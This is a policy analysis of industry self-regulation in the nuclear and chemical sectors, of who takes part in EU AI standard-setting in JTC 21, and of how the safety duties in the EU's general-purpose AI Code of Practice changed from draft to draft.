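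INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more writing the report. They avoided checklists because INPO thought these would encourage managers to tick boxes.

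INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and read out every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also had access to the grades and charged lower premiums for the best sites.

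INPO gained its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

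People who know both systems consider INPO more demanding than the NRC. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Automatic emergency shutdowns have also become much rarer since the 1980s, but the decline is hard to attribute to INPO because every operator belongs to it, leaving no comparison group, and federal regulation was operating throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour. It also asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO shares its results only with the utilities, the insurer and, in serious cases, the NRC.

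### Chemical companies who grade themselves

In the 1980s an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, belonging to the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. It contained over 100 management practices, covering pollution, process safety and relations with neighbours.

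The requirements of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, were almost entirely procedural. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste but could choose how much to reduce. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices or by phasing out a dangerous solvent.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
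|---|---|---|
| Who judged performance | Inspectors, many from rival utilities | The company itself |
| Who learned the result | Every utility's chief executive and the insurer | The trade association |
| What followed a bad result | A public explanation to peers, higher premiums, or closure | Offers of help and gentle pressure |

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and products. Members started out dirtier than others in the same line of business, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period studied, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members improved faster than before.

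That comparison doesn't show that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, because companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have been more likely to join. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, and the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this second test relied on few cases. They concluded, cautiously, that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

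In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later dealt with self-selection more cleverly, by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. If New Jersey regulators press a company to clean up its plant there, the whole company may join, including its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana. They found no reduction in members' pollution between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the programme.

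However, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large. The pollution studies alone are therefore not enough to call Responsible Care a failure.

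### Why the two industries differed

Executives have more reason to police a competitor when the competitor's accident would hurt them too. As an invented example, suppose a badly run plant has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and pressure from its peers would halve the risk. If a nuclear disaster would cost every other utility $1 billion because the public turned against all reactors, each gains an average of $5 million a year from applying the pressure. If a chemical disaster would cost every other company $10 million, each gains only $50,000, which might not cover the executives' time. Peer pressure was probably also easier to organize in the nuclear industry because INPO had only 26 chief executives to bring together, while the chemical association had about 180 members.

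Chemical companies did share some of the risk from one another's accidents. After Bhopal, polls found that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Barnett and King found that an accident at one company hurt others, but less so after Responsible Care began. The programme thus protected members from each other's mistakes, which may have given them less reason to correct those mistakes. King and Lenox note that fishermen who overfish lose the fish, whereas a trade association can sometimes protect its members by improving their reputation without reducing their pollution.

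Shared exposure might also explain why Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a plant that emits slightly more than its neighbour attracts little attention. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

Sanctions are the other obvious difference. The chemical association could expel a member that persistently broke the code, but it never did in the period King and Lenox studied. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This is partly because competition law often limits how far companies may jointly punish a competitor.

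Outside inspection alone doesn't seem to have been enough to reduce accidents. The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. An auditor can certify that a company has a waste programme but can't make it reduce waste, and certification had no equivalent of a grade read out to rivals or a higher insurance bill.

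INPO's sanctions also depended on people outside the industry. Its inspectors had complained about Peach Bottom for years, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. Federal rules set binding minimum requirements for the utilities, and INPO could press for more because members knew it could report serious problems to the regulator. Industry-only standard-setting was strict in this case, but a regulator was ready to step in, so the case is poor evidence for what companies would do alone.

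That arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to rules INPO developed for much larger plants. New companies may not yet see their fortunes as tied to those of the older utilities, and they haven't seen how much money fewer shutdowns can save. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chair has justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

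## Who sits on AI standards committees, and how developers take part differently

American safety committees limit each side's share of the votes to keep any one side from dominating. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the European AI standards, works under a looser duty that doesn't set a share for any group. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of interested parties, including small firms and groups that speak for society.

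Committee membership matters partly because the AI Act leaves large questions open. The risk that remains in a high-risk system, including the risk to fundamental rights, must be "acceptable". Measurement alone can't settle what is acceptable, just as it can't settle how much bias may remain. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that EU policymakers appeared to be relying on technical standards for detailed guidance on rights. She thought standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to provide it.

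### Who writes, who votes and who only speaks

Individual experts write the standards in JTC 21's working groups. JTC 21 had five such groups in January 2025, when Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying by companies, published *Bias baked in*. The experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. A convenor runs each group and judges when its members have reached consensus.

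The national standards bodies make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each has its own AI committee, called a mirror committee, whose members agree on a national position. A delegation then presents that position at JTC 21's plenary meetings. The head of the delegation may not depart from the position, but has often done enough work on the subject to have considerable influence over it.

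Four organisations receive EU money to represent people whom companies and governments might overlook. The amounts in the table are for one year and cover all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | EU funding | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
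| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

None of the four has a vote, but they can argue in the working groups and comment on drafts. Other civil society groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

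Seven Commission officials also attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They explain what the Act requires and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote on it.

### Two counts that disagree

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were on the committee or were described by others as being on it, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles.

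| Employer or affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not stated in the published breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Euronews (2025) reported that companies and consultancies together made up 55% of "the 143 members taking part", but that list was incomplete, since the Commission had put the number of experts at more than 200. Euronews also counted at least three Google representatives, but two of the three had recently left the company.

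In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness ran its own survey, asking the experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent, among other things. The European Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

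The full results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's public summary gives no figure for any single category, so it is impossible to be certain why the counts differ. But the word "independents" could explain the whole gap, because a self-employed consultant might well tick that box on a questionnaire even if a company was paying for her time. The next table applies both ways of classifying consultants to the same 143 people. It puts the 29 people without a stated affiliation under "everyone else", since Corporate Europe Observatory didn't count them as working for companies or consultancies.

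| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Counted with companies | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Counted as independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

Counting just seven of the consultants as independent instead of industry would turn the industry majority into a minority. Staff of a large consultancy such as Deloitte would probably not call themselves independent, but seven self-employed consultants might.

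The two counts may also have reached different people. Consultants have more to gain than ministry officials from mentioning the committee online, because advertising their expertise wins them work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias. The survey may have missed people too. The Commission doesn't say how many experts answered, so outsiders can't tell whether those who didn't reply would have changed the result.

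The dispute over who has the majority is partly about consultants, and a headcount can't resolve it without information on who pays them. At a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear a speaker's name and country, but consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

### The inquiry into secrecy

A list of members with their employers would answer most of these questions. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it didn't hold them. The platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's papers shows officials only which national body appointed each expert.

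The committee's code of conduct is less strict than its critics suggest. *Bias baked in* quotes participants' commitment not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The full rule, which the Commission quotes, applies to people who use information from outside the official minutes, and it allows disclosure if the other person consents. But at least one participant from a non-profit believed that the rules forbade any discussion of who was on the committee, so participants may be more secretive than the code requires.

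Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked for published affiliations, a requirement that consultants name their clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

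In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but defended most of the secrecy. The Court had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argued that this ruling applies only after the Official Journal has cited a standard. Before then, it said, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

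This argument supports public access to a finished standard such as EN 18286, but not to the record of who argued for each clause. Outsiders can read and comment on a draft during the Enquiry, but they can't find out in time to act whether the group that wrote it was balanced.

The Commission also rejected treating JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides an AI system. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify withholding affiliations, since a developer's employee could name her employer and keep her seat. The Commission's only response on publishing the names and the papers was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

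Anjinho accepted part of the reply. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to include more people. But she still wanted to know whether it had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and she noted that the Court had not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed, though an ombudsman can't force it to comply.

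New legislation might change who takes part. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would place stronger duties on European and national standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add transparency rules, but it would let the EU make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, possibly by bodies with fewer outsiders than JTC 21 has. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of it.

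### National committees and SC 42

The experts in JTC 21's working groups may be more varied than the people who decide how their countries vote. Only a few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of them for its January 2025 report.

| National body | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
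| United Kingdom (BSI), 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |

Civil society's share was 4% in the French committee and 2% in the British one, compared with 9% among the experts Corporate Europe Observatory found in JTC 21. Britain's standards body still takes part in European standardisation, although Britain has left the EU. Three committees are too few to show a pattern across Europe, but if other national committees are similar, civil society is scarcest in the groups that control the votes. The four EU-funded organisations can't make up for this by voting.

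Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. One was Ireland's, and Microsoft and the Irish standards body co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at the company's Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. Sponsoring a meeting doesn't change a draft, and a delegation head has to present the position the national committee agreed on. But an anonymous JTC 21 expert said delegates still have discretion, since they can ask for clarification at the right moment or abstain in a way that leads others to object.

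Some of the text in European standards comes from SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two international bodies whose standards CEN and CENELEC often adopt. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined SC 42, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and several of its working groups had convenors from companies such as Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Nobody has published a recent count of its members. A 2004 study of ISO standards generally found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%, but it is too old and too broad to describe SC 42. People who knew both committees said that JTC 21 was more diverse and that large technology companies held nearly all the seats in SC 42.

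SC 42 matters to Europe because its texts often serve as first drafts for European standards. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. The European organisations that speak for consumers and workers have no automatic right to attend SC 42. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that even if they had that right, they would need twice the resources to use it.

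### What large developers can do that others can't

Most of the evidence on how people behave inside JTC 21 comes from interviews with more than ten participants by Corporate Europe Observatory, which chose which remarks to print. Several speakers are anonymous, and the named critics worked for a trade union federation, a consumer group and a civil liberties group. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, had less reason to take their side, but he agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits do all they can.

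The table compares large developers with four other groups. The first two rows are based mainly on the interviews, and the other three are partly inferred from the work each group does.

| | Large developers | Start-ups | Auditors and consultancies | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the time | An employer, often for several people | An employer who can spare few people | An employer or a client | A university, or nobody | EU grants for some, other funds for the rest |
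| National committees within reach | One in each country with an office | Usually one | Several, for the largest firms | Usually one | Few |
| Text they can bring | A company policy already in use | Often none | Audit checklists | Research methods | Demands based on rights and complaints |
| What they know best | How their own systems fail and what a repair costs | What a rule costs a small firm | What evidence an outsider can check | Whether a test measures what it should | How a system harms people |
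| What they can do about a bad text | Comply with the law another way | The same in theory, but at a cost they may not be able to afford | Little | Criticise it | Criticise it and refuse to endorse it |

#### Time

Experts usually pay for their own travel to meetings, and reading the drafts takes longer than the meetings do. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that taking part while consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, while some of the other experts had been working on standards for twenty years.

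The European Commission cites an evaluation that found EU money covers most of the four funded organisations' costs. This is an improvement on ANSI's system, which doesn't require standards bodies to pay consumers' costs. But the organisations told the evaluators that they still struggled with the length and expense of the process. They also have to spread the money across every standard they follow, while a large developer can hire someone to work only on AI standards.

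A member of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. In a committee like that, the standards may depend more on which members have time to write than on who belongs to the committee.

#### Seats in several countries

A company can join the standards body of every EU country where it has a branch. Interviewees said large companies also paid consultants to attend in countries where they had no office. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager.

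Under this arrangement, a company with a small share of the seats can have a large influence. As an invented example, suppose ten national committees have 20 active members each, and a company has one employee on seven of them. That is 3.5% of the 200 seats. If each employee writes her committee's comment on a clause that nobody else has had time to study, and her colleagues accept it, seven of the ten countries will bring the same position to JTC 21. Delegates from the other three may reasonably mistake this for broad agreement.

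The largest consultancies could do this too, and the German testing company DEKRA had two people in the count. Start-ups and academics rarely can. A European civil society organisation might have members in several countries, but the Commission reports that the four funded organisations find national participation fragmented and think this weakens them in Europe.

#### The first text

Work on a new standard often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that companies submit their internal policies, and that those that already have a policy can set the framing. If the committee accepts a company's text, that company can comply at little cost, while its competitors have to adapt to its way of working.

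A start-up may have no written material to contribute. An academic can propose a better test, but perhaps not a whole management system in the form a standard needs. Civil society groups can write amendments to other people's drafts.

One advantage of using a company policy as the first draft of a standard is that somebody has already followed it. The Marine Stewardship Council had to delay version 3 of its standard after fisheries complained about rules they couldn't apply. A draft based on a working policy is less likely to have this problem, but it is also unlikely to require much that the company doesn't already do.

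#### Private knowledge

Only the developer of a recruitment tool may know how its error rates changed during testing, which fixes were tried and what they cost. If the developer tells the committee that a stricter limit is impossible, the other members can't easily check. Even without such a claim, their lack of knowledge makes them cautious, because they don't want to write a rule that no product can meet.

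Other committee members know things that the developer doesn't. A trade union official may have heard that managers treat the tool's score as final, although the instructions call it advice. An auditor may know from other clients that a test said to be impossible is routine, but have promised those clients confidentiality. The committee could look for another union official or academic, but only the developer has its test records. A committee could reduce this advantage by asking for the data behind a claim that a test is impossible, or by having an independent laboratory try it.

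#### The choice not to use the standard

A developer that dislikes a harmonised standard can show by other means that it meets the AI Act. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own case. A start-up is more likely to need the standard, so it is less able to threaten to bypass it.

Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to keep the work in ISO and IEC. The long argument over whether to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 added to this suspicion. Nobody produced evidence of intent, and new subject matter and real disagreement would also cause delay.

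Civil society groups can threaten to say publicly that the standard is worthless. That threat is stronger against a label that depends on shoppers' trust than against a standard that gets its legal effect from being cited in the Official Journal. To stop a weak AI standard, campaigners would have to persuade the Commission not to cite it, or persuade a member state or the European Parliament to object formally.

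### The case for having developers in the room

The European Commission gives two reasons for the central role of industry. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and companies are the main users of the result. Both reasons are sound. Mattel's infant sleeper shows the risk of a committee that lacks medical knowledge, and a committee without engineers could fail just as badly. But these reasons only support hearing from developers, and don't show that developers need most of the seats or the job of editor.

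Companies do not act as a bloc either. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives in Corporate Europe Observatory's count were European, and they came from industries as different as telecoms and medical devices. Most of the European companies had only one representative. Nearly a quarter of the 54 worked for American companies, or about 13 people, the same number as civil society had. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the makers of large general-purpose models wanted the duties to fall on the companies that used their models, and those companies had strong reason to want the duties to fall on the makers.

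Such disagreements give campaigners possible allies. A hospital supplier that builds on someone else's model may support a rule that makes the model's developer disclose test results. The supplier is less likely to side with campaigners on a rule that raises everyone's costs. In the earlier bargaining example, the five parties disagreed about the right level, but the laxest of them still limited how strict the result could be.

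Defenders can also point to Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (how a developer shows that its system meets the rules). Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, so large developers don't preside over three of the most important standards. This is good evidence against the claim that they control every important post, but weaker evidence that the standards will be strict. In van der Ven's study of sustainability standards, about half of the small firms' successful comments asked for weaker rules, and hardly any asked for stronger ones. Small firms may agree with large developers that a test costs too much, even if they disagree about who should lead the drafting.

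Civil society is also better represented than usual. The European Commission (2025) wrote that many more organisations and experts in fundamental rights were taking part than in work on standards for other product safety laws. It gave no figures, but participants on the other side agreed that participation was higher than usual. The few civil society representatives in the working groups said they were active and making a difference. Dornier was more cautious, saying that nobody would know whether this participation had an impact until the votes were over.

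### From seats to influence, and from influence to weaker text

The counts show that companies and their consultants hold a large share of the places, perhaps a majority, and that civil society holds few. Evidence from other fields gives good reason not to infer how strict a standard is from such counts. The fishery council for Alaska kept strict catch limits with hardly any members from outside the fishing industry. In Newig and colleagues' study of environmental decisions, participants' power predicted a strict result more reliably than how well they represented the public.

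The interviews are better evidence of influence than the counts because they describe who writes first drafts, who edits them and who coordinates across countries. They also include cases where companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, despite what one expert called a big push from large technology companies, and the Commission judged that standard unsuitable for the purpose. Developers therefore seem to have strong influence but not control. Their degree of influence is hard to judge from a dozen or so interviews, mostly with people who noticed the companies' tactics because they had lost out to those companies.

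Neither kind of evidence shows that the text became weaker. Hallensleben said that many participants preferred standards that describe best practice to standards with enforceable requirements. To learn whether they got what they wanted, someone has to compare the drafts clause by clause and find out who asked for each change.

The minutes would help with the second step. JTC 21's members already receive them, along with a list of participants. If CEN and CENELEC published the minutes with affiliations, or let researchers read them in confidence, researchers could check whether developers' proposals succeeded more often than others' and whether the successful ones lowered a requirement or only clarified it. Without the minutes, outsiders can see that a clause disappeared between two drafts but can't tell who asked for its removal.

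Some of the work has since moved into smaller groups. In October 2025 the body above JTC 21 asked it to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the late standards faster, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Civil society's most committed experts could qualify, and a small group can settle wording that a large meeting would argue over for months. But the rule favours experts who have had the time to be active so far, and an organisation with one expert can sit in only one drafting group at a time.

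## How AI requirements changed from draft to draft

Outsiders can follow how a requirement changed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but not in JTC 21, which keeps its working drafts and minutes private. Three drafts of the Code came out between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. The second draft also explains many of its changes and describes who asked for them.

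General-purpose AI models are large models, like those behind chatbots, that companies can build into many products. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones, who must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms, such as help with making biological weapons), report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Code sets out one way to meet these duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the drafters' estimate that the safety provisions would apply to only 5 to 15 companies at any time.

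Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, but warn that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Thirteen authors and about 1,000 commenters

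The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, nine of whom wrote the safety chapter. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) say the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Independence did not rule out a background in industry. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the safety chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

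About 1,000 stakeholders joined the process, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a Commission notice. They had two weeks to comment in writing on the first draft, and the chairs received 354 submissions. At the working group meetings, the chairs invited a balanced selection of participants to speak, and the rest could ask questions.

Developers had these opportunities and their own workshops with the chairs. The first workshop took place before there was a draft. It was one of the two sources for the first draft, along with an open consultation that drew 427 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Workshops for civil society came much later. The Commission was still planning them when it issued the third draft in March 2025, according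 to its *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

Developers, like everyone else outside the group of chairs, couldn't write or veto the Code's text, and the chairs could ignore what developers told them. In JTC 21, by contrast, company employees can edit a standard and delay a clause by objecting to it.

### Five safety duties

The labels in this table compare each version with the one to its left.

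| Duty | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Independent experts test the model | Clearer but weaker: only for new risks or where the developer lacks expertise | Mostly stronger: required, with two exemptions |
| Risks every developer must assess | Six named risks | Clearer: five, after a merger | Weaker list of four, but a clearer duty to search for others |
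| Incident reporting | Serious incidents, with a confusing mention of near misses | Clearer on incidents, weaker on near misses | Stronger: first reports due within 2 to 15 days |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports | Weaker: developers may remove trade secrets | Weaker: summaries, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Protection of whistleblowers | A general commitment | Clearer: lists the main duties in EU law | Weaker: part of a measure on "healthy risk culture" |

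External evaluation caused the sharpest disagreement. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported the original proposal for independent testing before deployment. Some commenters wanted a stricter version, and others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that qualified assessors were scarce and that the rule could become a system of official approval before release.

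The chairs responded by requiring outside assessors only if a developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If the developer searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

The third draft made it harder for developers to opt out of external assessment, and industry objected. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register with no named author that argues the developers' case, asked the chairs to make external assessment optional. The Code would then encourage, but not require, it when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available.

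According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text requires external evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Replacing "or" with "and" would have made the exemption much narrower, because a developer would have had to meet both conditions. The next table assumes that an evaluator is available.

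| Situation | Second draft | Industry paper's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risk, expert developer | Required | Optional | Required |
| New risk, developer without expertise | Required | Encouraged | Required |
| No more risk than a model on the market, but no comparison with one that complies with the Code; expert developer | Exempt | Optional | Required |
| Similarly safe to a model that complies with the Code; developer without expertise | Required | Optional | Exempt |

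The industry paper's request would have let the most capable developers test new and dangerous models entirely by themselves. The chairs rejected it. Under the final rule, though, a shortage of qualified evaluators would still let many developers use the second exemption.

#### Which risks count

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft shortened the list by making automated AI research part of a broader risk, loss of human oversight.

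The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list, leaving developers to decide whether to consider it. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the range of risks had narrowed. The final text kept only the four remaining risks on the list, but it also required developers to search for others in a structured way, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers must now look into discrimination, though they may conclude that their models pose no systemic risk of that kind.

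The industry paper had also asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list, arguing that it depends on how a company uses a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. The chairs kept it on the list. The difficulty of measuring manipulation justifies caution about test results, but it is a weak reason not to test, particularly when the model's developer may be the only one able to do so before release.

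#### Incidents, publication and whistleblowers

A near miss is a serious incident that almost happened. The first draft mentioned near misses in one place but not in another, so the second draft only encouraged developers to report them. The industry paper later objected to the third draft's duties to track and report near misses. In the final text, developers must at least take near misses into account when they identify risks, and a near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable can trigger a review of the developer's whole safety framework.

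The publication requirements became steadily weaker. Developers had said that publishing their model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs responded by letting them cut sensitive commercial information where its value to society was small, and publish their existing model cards instead of a summary. The final text requires even less. Developers must give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, so this change mostly affects researchers and campaigners who want to check the companies themselves.

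Employees lost less whistleblower protection between the second and third drafts than the text suggests. The second draft listed duties from an existing EU directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and protecting the employee from dismissal. By the third draft, the protections seemed "stripped back", in the Ada Lovelace Institute's words, but the directive is still law whether or not the Code repeats it. Employees did lose a clear statement of their rights in a document their managers would read, and some suggestions that went beyond the directive, such as anonymous channels for reporting concerns about these models.

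#### No fixed limit on risk

All four versions let developers define how much risk is acceptable. In the second draft, each developer had to describe a level of risk it considered unacceptable, if possible on a scale that allowed comparison between developers. In the final text, each developer describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. So although the Code contains many procedural requirements, it sets no common limit on, for example, how much help a model may give someone building a weapon.

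This makes it harder to judge the removal of the "key performance indicators" from the third draft, which LexisNexis (2025) reported. Many of these indicators measured paperwork. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met the target by defining levels so extreme that no model would reach them. Other indicators would have been more useful, such as one for giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

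Reviews also became less frequent. The second draft suggested that developers check every six months whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. The final text requires a check every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think something is wrong. Models change several times a year, so they can change several times between routine checks.

### Who asked for what

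Civil society groups and industry bodies both criticized the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute called its safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", though it welcomed the tighter rule on external assessment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, said the draft was moving further from the spirit of the AI Act. In *EU AI Act* (2025), WITNESS objected to the changes on transparency and risk assessment. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reported that technology industry bodies still saw serious problems, including "burdensome" external assessments.

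Either side can exaggerate, so complaints from both don't show that the chairs found the right balance. What happened to particular requests is better evidence. The chairs rejected the industry paper's requests to make external evaluation voluntary and to remove manipulation from the list, which were probably its two most important safety requests. Its requests for simplification had more success. The safety part went from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, although much of the reduction came from merging commitments. The chairs also dropped a separate early assessment of each model, which the paper had called premature because it would often be due before training finished.

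The second draft shows a similar pattern in the earlier round. Developers got easier publication rules and a narrower external assessment duty, and the draft confirmed that their model reports were due at release, not before. Other commenters got a fuller section on whistleblowers. Few people objected to external testing after release, and the chairs expanded that section. In the sustainability standards that van der Ven studied, requests for weaker rules succeeded three and a half times as often as requests for stronger ones, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the Code.

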